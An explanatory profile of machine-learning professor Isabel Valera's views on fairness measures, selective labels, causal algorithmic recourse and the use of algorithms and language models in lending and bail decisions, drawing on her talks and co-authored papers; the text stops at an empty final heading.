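# Isabel Valera's public positions on trustworthy machine learning and the regulation of automated decisions

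## Who is Isabel Valera, and what questions does she ask about automated decisions?

Isabel Valera is Professor of Machine Learning at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out rules from past data. Valera studies what happens when institutions use such programs to decide whether to lend to someone, hire them, or release them before trial. In lectures and project texts since 2020, she has criticised the technical assumptions behind them. She has also come to argue that the design of these systems should incorporate the goals of the people they affect and of the authorities that regulate them.

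Valera's field is often called ethical or trustworthy machine learning. In the abstract of a 2020 conference keynote, reproduced in LOD 2020's *New Keynote Speaker*, she traced it to worries among civil organisations, governments and researchers that automated decisions could be unfair and hard to understand. Researchers responded by proposing definitions of fairness and mechanisms to make algorithms fair and explainable. Valera judged the results "still far from being perfect".

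Valera earned her master's degree (2012) and doctorate (2014) at the University Carlos III in Madrid, according to her profile page, *Isabel Valera*. She then held postdoctoral posts at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany and at the University of Cambridge, and later led an independent group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. In April 2020 she became a professor in Saarbrücken. She is a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and has received a European Research Council Starting Grant of 1.5 million euros, as Saarland Informatics Campus announced in *4.5 million euros in EU funding for Saarbrücken computer science research*.

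Valera's group sorts its research under fair, interpretable and robust machine learning, according to Saarland University's *Machine Learning group* page. Roughly, an algorithm is fair in this sense if it does not disadvantage people because of their gender, race or similar traits. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it reached its output, and robust if it keeps working when the data are messier or less familiar than those it learned from. The notice *Isabel Valera becomes full professor at Saarland University* also included "flexible", and the group still does a good deal of general modelling work, with applications in fields including medicine and psychiatry. Several of its 2026 papers concern variational autoencoders, models that compress data into a few hidden variables and generate new examples from them. Valera therefore comes to the regulation of algorithms as someone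 who builds them, and much of what she says in public is about the assumptions that builders make.

### Consequential decisions

Valera uses the term "consequential decisions" across her talks. At the start of *Ethical Machine Learning*, a lecture at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) on 12 February 2021, she explained that it refers to settings where an algorithm supplements or even replaces human supervision, and where the outcome may have important consequences for the life of the person concerned.

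Her examples were pretrial bail, credit and hiring. In a bail case, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and Valera noted that machine learning informs some of the tools used in the United States. She mentioned the COMPAS dataset, a much-studied set of records on defendants whom a commercial tool had scored for their risk of reoffending. In credit, a lender wants to know who will repay. She said machine learning was becoming "more and more ubiquitous" in both credit and hiring.

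In *(un)Fairness in algorithmic decision-making*, the slides of a talk at the Gender Summit on 15 April 2021, Valera uses a small table of loan applicants to show how an algorithm applies old records to a new case. Each row is a past applicant. The columns hold a sensitive feature (a recorded attribute, such as gender or race, that marks membership of a group at risk of discrimination), income, previous loans, credit card, and whether the person repaid. The algorithm learns from these rows how the other columns relate to repayment. A new applicant then arrives with an income of 2.2k, between the 1.5k and 2.7k of the two earlier applicants, and the algorithm fills the empty last column with a prediction. Before that prediction becomes a decision, somebody has to settle how likely repayment must be for the lender to say yes, and whether a member of staff may overrule the result.

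Valera's definition covers both a judge who reads a score before deciding and an online lender whose software refuses an application without anyone looking at it. She has drawn the category even more broadly for a wider audience. In the press release on her grant, Saarland Informatics Campus quotes her as naming loans, jobs and personalised advertising as "sensitive areas" where AI is already in use. Advertising differs from the other two because a single advert rarely changes someone's life, although a job advert shown only to men might.

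### What "aligned" means in her talks

Valera told the Erlangen audience that she would spend less time on methods than on assumptions and the problems that follow when researchers make them carelessly. She said the "big question" is how to make sure that these algorithms and their decisions are "aligned with human goals and values". She added that what people want depends on their role in such decisions. For example, the owner of an algorithm may want it to be precise and perform well because that maximises the company's profit.

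In AI safety research, "alignment" usually refers to whether an AI system pursues the aims that its developers or users intend, and much of that research is about very capable systems that might not. Valera uses the word to refer to whether a decision about one borrower, defendant or job candidate serves the goals of the people with a stake in it. General searches for her talks, interviews and news coverage turned up no statement from her on catastrophic AI risk, a pause in AI development or an open letter, but none of the searches targeted these subjects by name.

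### Three questions and three parties

Two months after Erlangen, at the Gender Summit, Valera presented the different roles as three questions on one slide. She repeated the question about human goals and values below them.

An applicant wants to know why an automated decision came out as it did, and also "what should I do to get a more favourable outcome next time?" A good answer to one question can be useless for the other. For example, someone who learns that a lender turned them down because of their age can't change their age to get a better result. Valera was already working on the second question by 2020, when she used algorithmic recourse as the example in her keynote. Algorithmic recourse means the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one.

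Another question on the slide is "Is the system fulfilling existing discrimination laws?" Answering it usually requires comparing how the system treats many people from different groups, which takes data that no individual applicant has. The word "existing" makes the standard the law already in force, not an ideal of fairness that a researcher might prefer. Valera names no statute or country on the slide.

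Valera has the owner ask, "Which features about applicants should I collect to maximize profit?" A feature is one recorded attribute, a column in the loan table. The question is about data collection rather than the algorithm, which matters because the choice of features comes before any model exists and limits everything that follows. In her 2020 keynote abstract, she had already asked for a "holistic view" of the system, from data collection before training to deployment in the real world.

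The answers to the three questions can conflict. Suppose a lender starts to record gaps in applicants' employment. If the gaps help to predict repayment, profit goes up, and a lender that looks only at profit has no reason to notice two problems. The gaps may count against women who stopped work to look after children, which a regulator would want to know. And an applicant who asks what to do next time cannot undo a past gap.

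Valera later named the parties behind the questions. They appear in *Society-Aware Machine Learning*, Saarland University's public description of the project funded by her European grant, which was due to start in early 2023. Owners are the experts who design an algorithm, consumers are the people it affects, and regulators are the experts who set the framework for its use. The applicant on the slide is therefore a consumer, the profit-seeker is an owner, and compliance with discrimination law is a matter for the regulator.

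The fit is close but not perfect. An applicant's lawyer or the lender's own compliance staff could also ask whether the system obeys discrimination law. "Owner" is a slightly awkward label for a bank that buys its scoring software from a supplier, because the bank takes the profit but did not design the software. The sample goals also changed in the project. Profit still belongs to the owner, but the consumer's sample benefit is access to information and the regulator's sample risk is "societal polarization", both of which suit a social media platform better than a loan office. Valera kept the slide's three roles in the project but applied them to a wider range of systems.

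### The public record from 2020 to 2026

Valera has made most of her public statements to academic audiences, and she tends to reuse an abstract for several talks before moving on to a new theme. Announcements with the same text are therefore evidence of only one statement, and an abstract shows what a speaker meant to argue but gives little of the argument.

Valera's earliest group of talks is about ethical machine learning in general. It includes the 2020 keynote, an Oxford online seminar on 26 January 2021, the Erlangen lecture, and a lecture at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, *Ethical ML*, whose video only members of that university can open. The abstracts share most of their sentences. By the Oxford seminar, *Ethical ML* (2021), Valera had added a discussion of fair decision-making and a warning that wrong technical assumptions "may indeed come at a high social cost". The Erlangen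 lecture has the most material available, with a recording of just under 92 minutes and an automatic transcript. The video page displays only 50 of the transcript's 508 lines, which stop while she is describing the owner's interest. The transcript also gets several names wrong, so its exact wording is not always reliable.

The Gender Summit deck is the best written source for Valera's views on fairness. All of its slides are public, and they contain definitions, a diagram of methods and a closing list of open questions. They do not include her spoken commentary, so readers have to guess some of the steps between slides.

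Valera had used recourse as an example in the keynote and in the Oxford and Erlangen talks, and later in 2021 it became the main subject of whole events. In July she helped organise a workshop on it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Six organisers, including Tsirtsis and Karimi, jointly wrote the description, *ICML Workshop on Algorithmic Recourse*, so it is weaker evidence of her personal position than a talk of her own. On 22 September she gave an online talk, *Algorithmic recourse* (2021), at the research institute IST Austria. She used almost the same abstract for another talk with that title in the AI for Good series of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A video index lists the recording under 1 December 2021.

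Valera next turned to cause and effect. She gave a seminar for the Max Planck Society on 24 May 2023, *Causality for ethical ML* (2023), and a colloquium at LMU Munich on 25 June 2025, *Practical Causal Reasoning as a Means for Ethical ML* (2025). Only the abstracts of these two talks remain, while an undated seminar for the Spanish institute DaSCI, *Causethical ML*, has both an abstract and a recording. All three abstracts first discuss using causal reasoning to study fairness and interpretability, and the practical obstacles to doing so. In the Munich and DaSCI talks, Valera added a technical remedy, generative models that can estimate what would happen, or would have happened, if some feature had been different.

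Valera's most recent lecture on record, *Society-centered AI* (2025), took place in Saarbrücken on 21 November 2025, and its abstract and recording are online. The host institute's summer programme had listed the same title for 4 July (I2SC, 2025). She described her work on algorithmic fairness as a "never-ending learning journey" and reviewed the wrong assumptions made along the way. She wrote that most of the resulting questions remain open and that generative AI makes them harder, and she promised "only a few answers but many open challenges". Her tone is more tentative than in her 2021 abstracts, where she announced what she would show.

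A search found no lecture by her from 2026. The evidence for that year comes from her group, which lists the project's results on Saarland University's *Society-Aware Machine Learning (SAML)* page. These include methods for lending decisions, for recourse and for weighing the interests of several parties.

Valera has made few direct statements to the general public. In the most substantial, quoted in the grant announcement, she says that algorithms need to take into account the interests of everyone affected if AI is not to discriminate. ELLIS's *Spotlight on Isabel Valera* (2025) quotes her only on the visibility of women in the field. She has also been a guest on two podcasts from Saarbrücken, both without a date or a transcript. The producers' blurb for POLL's *Exploring society aware machine learning and fair algorithms* mentions bias in the data behind decisions on jobs and credit. The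 notes to Saarland Informatics Campus' *What is Fairness in Machine Learning* contain only links and a description of the campus.

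## Why does she say that a fairness measure is not enough?

A fairness measure is a statistical test of whether an algorithm treats groups equally. Valera does not reject such measures, and much of her Gender Summit deck explains them, but she objects to relying on them alone. A lender can pass the test even if its data leave out everyone it turned down, or if its staff make decisions in a way the test does not capture.

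### Three measures

Valera's slides define discrimination as wrongfully putting people at a disadvantage because they belong to a social group, such as a race or gender. No computer can check that directly, so researchers have to turn what she calls a "fuzzy definition" into something they can measure. She gives three conditions, which she takes from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Each relates a sensitive feature Z, the true outcome Y (whether the borrower repays) and the prediction Ŷ. If the lender simply follows the prediction, they mean the following:

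- Independence (Ŷ ⟂ Z): both groups have the same approval rate.
- Separation (Ŷ ⟂ Z | Y): people who would repay have the same approval rate in both groups, and so do people who would default.
- Sufficiency (Y ⟂ Z | Ŷ): the same share of approved applicants repays in both groups, and the same share of refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay it. One lender approves exactly those people. Another approves 50 in each group, so it refuses 10 people in A who would repay and accepts 10 in B who would default.

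| Share of people (group A / group B) | Approve exactly the repayers | Approve 50 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants who get a loan | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| Repayers who get a loan | 100% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Defaulters who get a loan | 0% / 0% | 0% / 17% |
| Borrowers who repay | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% |

The lender who picks only repayers meets separation and sufficiency but not independence. Equal approval numbers meet independence and break the other two.

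Real lenders do not know in advance who will repay, which makes the choice harder. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each group, which satisfies separation. Group A gets 48 good loans and 8 bad ones, and group B gets 32 good and 12 bad. About 86% of A's borrowers repay but only 73% of B's, so sufficiency fails. In general, a lender who makes mistakes cannot satisfy both conditions when the groups repay at different rates.

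Valera concludes in her slides that there is "no universal definition" of fairness, because different situations call for different measures. She pairs independence with data in which the recorded outcome is a past decision that may be biased, and separation with data that record the ground truth. For example, if the recorded outcomes are the past choices of hiring managers who favoured men, an algorithm that copies them perfectly meets separation, because separation treats those choices as correct. Independence does not use the recorded outcomes. Loan repayment is a more trustworthy record than a manager's opinion, but lenders have it only for people who got a loan.

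### Causes of unfairness

Engineers can enforce a fairness measure by changing the data before training, the training itself, or the predictions afterwards. None of these steps requires them to find out why the groups differ. Valera lists several causes, and they need different remedies.

An algorithm learns the human biases and stereotypes in historical data. There is also less data on minority groups, so the algorithm makes more errors about them. The features may be less informative for these groups, or collected less reliably. A lender, for example, can learn little from the credit history of someone who has just moved to the country. More data would help with scarcity but not with bias, because the added decisions would be prejudiced too.

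She also warns that AI tends to find proxies, which are other features that reveal the sensitive one. A lender that deletes the gender column may still have a column for part-time work. The remaining cause she gives is that decisions skew the data, which then leads to poor predictions. It has its own slide in the deck, and Valera had studied it in detail with colleagues.

### Selective labels

A new lender might approve only applicants with high credit scores. It then learns whether those people repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It trains a model on these repayment records to choose its next borrowers. If the model wrongly rates some low scorers as bad risks, the lender refuses them and never gets the repayment data that would correct the mistake. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

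*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies lenders that learn from their own past approvals. Valera is the last of its five authors. In the paper's model, a repaid loan earns the lender 1 − c, a default costs c, and a refusal earns nothing. With c = 0.7, the lender breaks even when 70% of its borrowers repay. If it knew everyone's true chance of repaying, a fixed cut-off at 70% would be the most profitable rule. The paper proves that a lender learning from its past approvals can settle on a worse rule if its old rule shut out people worth lending to.

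They illustrated this with FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, for a population of 80% white and 20% black applicants. For a range of starting cut-offs between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 scores each time, trained a model on the repayments of applicants above the cut-off, and tested the resulting decision rule on a million simulated applicants. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, however much data the lender collected. Yet these rules achieved demographic parity, another name for independence, so a regulator who looked only at that measure would have passed them. Lower starting cut-offs could produce nearly optimal decisions, with less disparity than the most profitable rule.

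Starting with a low cut-off is not a complete fix, because any fixed cut-off excludes somebody. Kilbertus and colleagues also studied lenders who repeatedly retrain their models. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes an error on its training data. If the model is right about every borrower it approved, such a method leaves it unchanged. The model may be wrong about the people it refused, but those errors never appear in the training data, so a lender that starts out too strict stays that way.

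They propose an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The lender corrects for the uneven chances when it learns from repayment records. If one type of applicant had a one in ten chance of a loan, each record from that type counts ten times. When the chances are very small, the few borrowers who happen to be approved count so heavily that the estimates become unstable.

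The researchers tested the idea on two invented populations and on the COMPAS records. In one invented population, the worthwhile applicants fell into two separate ranges of scores, and the fixed rule never found the lower one. On COMPAS, the fixed rule had a slight early lead, but by step 100 of 200 the exploring policies had accumulated more utility (benefit minus cost). They also consistently showed smaller racial gaps in release rates. When the researchers forced the gap to zero, utility fell. They treated the COMPAS data as ground truth, although they thought it probably suffered from selective labels itself.

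Valera quotes this paper on her slide headed "Wrong assumptions may amplify unfairness". The wrong assumption is that the data represent everyone who applies. The sentence she quotes is about models that "amplify unfairness beyond the levels exhibited by the (unfair) optimal policy". The optimal policy is the best rule that a fully informed decision-maker could use. In the paper, the quoted sentence describes one of two invented populations. In the other, more profitable decisions could go with larger gaps between groups. In her Oxford abstract, Valera wrote more broadly that algorithms may amplify the unfairness already in the data. The experiments support that claim, but they do not show how often this happens in real institutions.

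A lender can't observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid, but it still has their application forms. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) later introduced a method that also learns from these forms. After 200 steps on real-world datasets, the method had accumulated more utility with less unfairness than versions that made less use of the forms.

### Can a lender or a judge decide at random?

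One objection to exploring policies is that two people with identical files can get different answers, and the one who loses can get no better explanation than bad luck. Valera raises this problem in one of the open questions at the end of her slides: "How to justify randomized decisions from a societal point of view?"

Kilbertus and colleagues gave part of an answer. They called it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, and showed that learning does not require anything so extreme. Under their "semi-logistic" policy, everyone the model rates as good enough gets a loan, and only the others enter a lottery. The selection need not be strictly random, since a lender could approve every nth applicant instead.

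This defence is strongest for small loans, where the lottery mostly adds approvals and the lender bears much of the loss. Even there, a borrower who wins the draw and then defaults may be left with debts and a worse credit record. The defence is much weaker for bail, where a defendant who loses the draw stays in jail and one who wins it may harm someone else by committing a crime. Valera and her co-authors left criminal justice to a wider debate about the ethics of such decisions.

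Valera's group has since found another reason to make decisions partly at random, unrelated to learning. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) used a German credit example and measured fairness by how equally the benefits of lending were spread across groups. At the same profit, partly random policies produced less inequality than fixed cut-offs. This is a good argument for a regulator who looks at averages, but it may not persuade an applicant rejected by chance.

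### Human decision-makers

Another open question on the slides is "How are decisions made in practice?" In many courts and banks, a person still makes the final decision, and different people may decide the same case differently. In *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018), Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez had already asked whether an institution could get fairer results from the same judges by changing who hears which case.

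In the model, each judge has a threshold and detains any defendant whose risk of reoffending reaches it. A biased judge has different thresholds for black and white defendants. In each round, the algorithm matches a batch of cases to judges, at most one case per judge, to maximize the total utility of the rulings it expects. If detention is worthwhile above a risk of 50%, a defendant at 70% should go to a judge strict enough to detain, and one at 30% to a judge lenient enough to release. The algorithm can also keep the gap between groups within a limit, but this makes the problem harder, and the available method guarantees only half of the best possible score.

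Usually nobody knows the thresholds, so the algorithm has to learn them from rulings. A judge who releases someone with a 40% risk, for example, must have a threshold above 40%. Valera and colleagues proved that always using the best current guess can fail, because the algorithm may never try a judge whose threshold it has guessed wrong. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the algorithm instead draws a plausible threshold at random each round, the loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds lead to about 10 times the loss. As in lending, the system has to explore before it can correct its mistakes.

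The COMPAS data do not identify the judges, so the researchers simulated 60 judges for 20 cases per round, over 197 rounds. Matching judges to cases with the algorithm led to higher utility and smaller racial gaps than picking judges at random, even when the algorithm had to learn the judges' thresholds. The paper shows these gains in graphs and gives no percentages. A mix of harsh and lenient judges made it easier to keep the racial gap within the limit, and the algorithm could still do so when half of the judges had thresholds that differed between races by a factor of 1.2.

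This is evidence that the matching works if judges behave as the model assumes. The researchers assumed that all judges estimate risk equally well and never change, and they named both as subjects for future work. The matching also raises a problem of principle, because the algorithm sends a defendant to the judge who is likely to rule as the risk score recommends. A human still signs the order, but the score strongly influences the decision by determining who signs. Random assignment at least stops anyone from steering a case towards a particular result, a benefit that the paper's utility function does not include.

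### Long-term fairness

Five years after the Gender Summit, Valera returned to selective labels in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), written with two researchers from the University of Campinas in Brazil. The paper showed that the problem affects the fairness measure as well as the model. Its clearest case is equality of opportunity, the half of separation that concerns people who would repay. If a lender approves 50 of the 60 repayers in group A but only 10 of the 40 in group B, the true approval rates for repayers are 83% and 25%. But the lender can identify repayers only among the people it approved, so its own data show a rate of 100% for both groups, however badly it treats group B.

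Independence avoids this problem, because anyone can check it by counting approvals, without knowing who would have repaid. A regulator therefore has to choose between a measure that is easy to check but ignores repayment and one that considers repayment but needs data that nobody has.

SELLF, a method by Valdrighi and colleagues, predicts the outcomes of refused applicants and limits how much wrong predictions can distort the measured gap between groups. The distortion depends on the size of the error and the share of people refused. If a lender refuses half of a group and overestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 10 percentage points, the whole group's rate looks 5 points higher than it is. SELLF can therefore improve the predictions or refuse fewer people in a group whose predictions are uncertain. To keep the true gap below a chosen limit, it keeps the measured gap and the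 possible distortion each within half of that limit.

The researchers tested this in a simulated loan market. Each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10, which rises after a repayment, falls after a default and stays the same after a refusal. SELLF ended with an average gap in equality of opportunity of 0.03, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap). Four comparison methods, one designed only to maximize profit and three designed to be fair using data on accepted applicants, had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. A version of one of these methods with access to everyone's true outcome had a gap of 0.05.

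Fairness greatly reduced the lender's profit. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units, and SELLF averaged 1,246, compared with about 1,625 to 1,630 for the four methods with large gaps, so it gained well under half as much. A variant that refused outright any applicant whose chance of approval was below 25% averaged slightly more, at 1,326, and kept the gap at 0.05. This suggests that a lender may not have to include everyone in the lottery, which is relevant to the objection to lotteries.

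Results were less striking elsewhere. In a simulation based on COMPAS, SELLF's gap was 0.05, against 0.06 to 0.13 for the same four methods. In another based on a Brazilian school exam, its gap was 0.12, and no method met the target of 0.05. The starting data were real, but the changes in people's circumstances were invented. The paper also concedes that letting a policy learn on real people may be infeasible where the consequences are serious.

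Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* that a fairness analysis of lending should cover a loan's amount, duration and interest rate as well as its approval, because unequal terms can affect who repays.

### Language models in loan approval

Valera's project has also tested using general-purpose language models to make loan decisions. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models, two of which had extra training on financial text, on loan datasets from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Because language models read text, the researchers had to turn each table row into words. They compared several formats, from a bare list of labels and values to a sentence about "a 32-year-old female" who wants a loan.

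Without examples to learn from, no model beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, when the data came in the standard format. Other formats produced a few modest wins. Many models approved or refused nearly everyone, which makes their fairness scores misleading. A rule that accepts or refuses every applicant has no gap between men and women on either of the study's measures, independence and equality of opportunity. The model LLaMA-3-8B scored a perfect 0.00 on both measures in all three countries, and a buyer who saw only those scores might think it the best choice. By contrast, one of the finance-trained models had a gap of 0.16 in equality of opportunity on the German data, twice that of logistic regression.

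The researchers then showed the models between two and eight worked examples, balanced by gender. The models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that counts both kinds of error, rose by between 4.9% and 59.6%, but fairness did not reliably improve. With eight examples, some formats produced gaps of more than 0.10 in equality of opportunity on the Ghanaian data.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy tells us little about the much stronger models of late 2026. The finding about format is more likely to last, because someone has to choose a format before any model can process an application. A bank could change who gets a loan by rewording the same facts, and a fairness test on one wording would not reveal this. The authors advise lenders to test several formats, and to use language models only as decision support until they clearly beat an established method in both accuracy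 and fairness.

### The holistic view

Valera's remedy, which she has called for since 2020, is a "holistic view" that runs from data collection to deployment. For a lender, this means asking whom its records leave out, how staff use the score, and how a loan or refusal affects the applicant's future chances. In her slides, she presents much of this as open questions, including how to collect data fairly and how to account for the effects of decisions. She also mentions "fairness beyond discrimination" there, without explaining it.

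Gupta, Valera and their co-authors similarly wrote in 2026 that fairness measures based on predictions capture only part of the path from a prediction to its effect on someone's life, though they do not regard such measures as flawed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo also accept that technical fixes alone cannot deal with the social and institutional sources of bias.

In her slides, Valera also asks whether an institution should use an algorithm at all. One slide reads, "Not because something is technically possible, it is the right thing to do." No fairness measure can settle that question, since it can only compare how a system treats different groups once somebody has decided to build it. On the same slide, Valera asks when and how to use algorithms, but she names no use that she would rule out.

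## What does she think a rejected applicant should be told?

Valera thinks a rejected applicant should get advice on how to act, as well as an explanation of the decision. In her keynote abstract for LOD 2020, she argued for a "shift of paradigm" from nearest counterfactual explanations to interventions. A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's features would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 more". An intervention is an action that changes one feature and, through it, any other features it affects. In the abstracts of her 2021 talks for IST Austria and AI for Good, Valera wrote that methods for finding counterfactual explanations do not directly provide recourse, because they leave out cause and effect.

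Counterfactual explanations leave out causal relationships by design. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, pointed out that people can make counterfactual statements without knowing any causal relationship. Valera had co-developed a method for finding such explanations, and her objection is to using them as advice.

### The nearest counterfactual and the cheapest action

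In *Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera express the difference as two optimisation problems. Here x stands for the applicant's present features and h(x) for the decision based on them.

- Nearest counterfactual: find the features x* that minimise dist(x*, x), subject to h(x*) ≠ h(x), where x* is plausible.
- Cheapest interventions: find the actions A that minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x)), A is feasible and x_A is plausible.

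The first problem is to find the most similar person who would get the loan, while the second is to find the easiest thing this applicant could do to get it. F is the set of causal equations that link the features. F⁻¹ maps the applicant's features back to the personal factors behind them, and F_A is F after the action has replaced some of its equations.

In the paper's loan example, the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least 225,000. The applicant earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000, which gives a total of 200,000. If nothing else changes, the applicant needs a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000.

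But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases their savings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the personal factor. On a salary of 75,000, the rule predicts savings of 22,500. The applicant has 25,000, so the personal factor is 2,500.
2. Apply the action, a raise to 85,000.
3. Predict the result. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

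Each extra unit of salary counts 2.5 times, once directly and another 1.5 times through savings, so the applicant needs a raise of about 13%, not 33%.

The nearest counterfactual in the paper is the other option, an extra 5,000 in savings. By the paper's measure, which divides each change by the range of that feature in the population, this takes the applicant about twice as much effort as the 10,000 raise. In money alone, the extra savings are the smaller change. The causal equations show what each action would achieve, but the claim that the raise is easier depends on how one measures effort.

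Ignoring causes makes the advice too demanding in this case, and in others the advice may not work at all. The paper's example is a farming team that moves a rice paddy uphill to improve its yield. If the temperature drops one degree for every 100 metres of height, the cold may cancel the benefit.

They also tried the method on German credit records, using causal equations estimated from the data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. With the causal method, the advice was to wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less, which they counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, following advice from the older approach required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. They calculated these figures as if the estimated equations were true, so the results show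 how much causal knowledge would help if the lender had it.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera still consider counterfactual explanations useful for checking a model for bias or errors. The two approaches give the same advice when the features a person changes do not affect any others.

### When nobody knows the causal equations

In both of her 2021 abstracts, Valera says that guaranteeing recourse requires complete causal knowledge. That would include knowing how much of a raise applicants would save, which a lender rarely knows. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), which she co-wrote, proves that no amount or type of data can guarantee recourse without the true causal equations, unless the action affects no other features.

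The reason is that two sets of equations can fit all possible data and still disagree about one person. Suppose half of all people have high savings, whether or not they get a raise. The same people might save in both cases, or a raise might turn every saver into a spender and every spender into a saver. Surveys and experiments couldn't distinguish these two theories, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the raise at the same moment. For an applicant with low savings, the first theory predicts that a raise will leave their savings low, and the second predicts that it will make them high.

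The paper offers two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. The first assumes that each feature is some unknown function of its causes plus a personal factor that follows a bell curve. It averages over many possible functions to get a range of likely results for this applicant. The second makes no assumption about the form of this relationship. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share all the features that the action cannot change. If the action is getting a raise, these might be people of the same age, gender and education.

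Both methods add a safety margin. If h is the predicted chance of approval and the cut-off is 0.5, the average of h must reach 0.5 + γ√Var(h). The more uncertain the result, the further past the cut-off the applicant has to aim. A larger γ makes the advice safer but more demanding.

The researchers tested the methods on a simulated loan market with seven features, whose true equations they had written themselves. The table shows the results for a simple lending model (logistic regression). Cost is the size of the recommended change, as a percentage of the features' range.

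| Method | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One linear estimate of the equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| One nonlinear estimate | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The single estimates fail so often because the advice that requires the least change takes an applicant only just past the cut-off, where a small error is enough for another refusal. The gap was much smaller when the lending model was a random forest, for which even the single estimates worked at least 92% of the time. In a smaller simulation that broke the first method's assumptions, that method's advice worked 95% of the time and the second method's worked every time.

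Both methods still need a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, and they assume that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Karimi and colleagues reply that every method of advising applicants makes causal assumptions. Advice from a counterfactual explanation assumes that people can change each feature without affecting the others, and a graph at least makes the assumptions visible, so that lenders and applicants can challenge them. This is a good reply to people who prefer the older approach, but it offers less help to an applicant who acts on advice from a wrong graph, and few applicants could judge whether a graph is right. Researchers are still working on the problem, as the title of *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) indicates.

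Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim object in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that earlier methods treat the applicant as fixed, although a second application takes place later and perhaps in different circumstances. Valera and her co-authors partly anticipated this in 2020, when they recommended the second method for cases where the hidden factors may change between applications. Plečko and colleagues go further by using records of the same people before and after they acted. A lender could use such records to check whether its advice works, but only after giving the advice and following up on the people who took it.

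### When one group has further to go

Valera also argues that recourse can be unfair even when predictions are not. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020), which she co-wrote, gives a credit card example. Two groups have the same average income, and the bank approves everyone above that average. Half of each group gets a card, and the bank's predictions are always right, so they count as fair by the usual measures. But incomes in one group are twice as spread out, so its rejected members have to raise their incomes by twice as much, on average, to be approved.

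The paper proposes two measures. The group measure compares the average effort of the easiest action that would reverse a rejection in each group. The individual measure compares the effort a person needs with what they would have needed had they belonged to another group, including all the effects on their other features. Equal averages do not ensure fairness to individuals, because unfairness to some members of a group can cancel out favours to others.

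On the Adult dataset, a much-used set of American census records, the measures showed the largest individual gap for an older woman who was not a US national and worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost route to a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been a man and a US national, it would have been to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5. The difference in advice is striking, but the size of the gap means little. The 67 is the number of extra hours, so the measure seems to treat one more hour of work a week like one more step on the education scale. *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a thesis from October 2026, makes the same complaint about the field in general, that researchers choose default cost measures arbitrarily and that these may not reflect what people prefer.

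A lender can make recourse fair to individuals by using only features that the sensitive feature does not influence, but this loses a lot of information. In one of the paper's simulations, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 67.3%. Using the personal factors behind the other features kept accuracy at 89.5%, but the simulation supplied the true values of those factors, which a real lender would have to infer.

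In the credit card example, changing the decision rule does not help. The only rules that make recourse perfectly fair approve everyone or no one. Valera and her co-authors therefore consider what they call a societal intervention, in this case a subsidy for the poorest members of the disadvantaged group. Their best version, also the most expensive they compared, lifts these people towards the cut-off without taking anyone past it, so those who reapply have less far to go. On the paper's scale, it reduces the average distance to the cut-off for rejected members of that group from about 1.6 to 0.9, compared with 0.8 in the other group.

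This example is the basis for a claim in Valera's 2021 abstracts that measuring the fairness of recourse helps to distinguish cases where society should act from cases where the lender should change its algorithm. The bank would pay for a stricter rule on its algorithm, while the public would pay for a subsidy. Valera and her co-authors do not say that society should always pay, and they leave the wider question to further study. A bank could misuse the argument to blame society for a gap caused by its own choice of features, so a regulator would want to see the causal evidence before accepting it.

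### Approval is not the same as repayment

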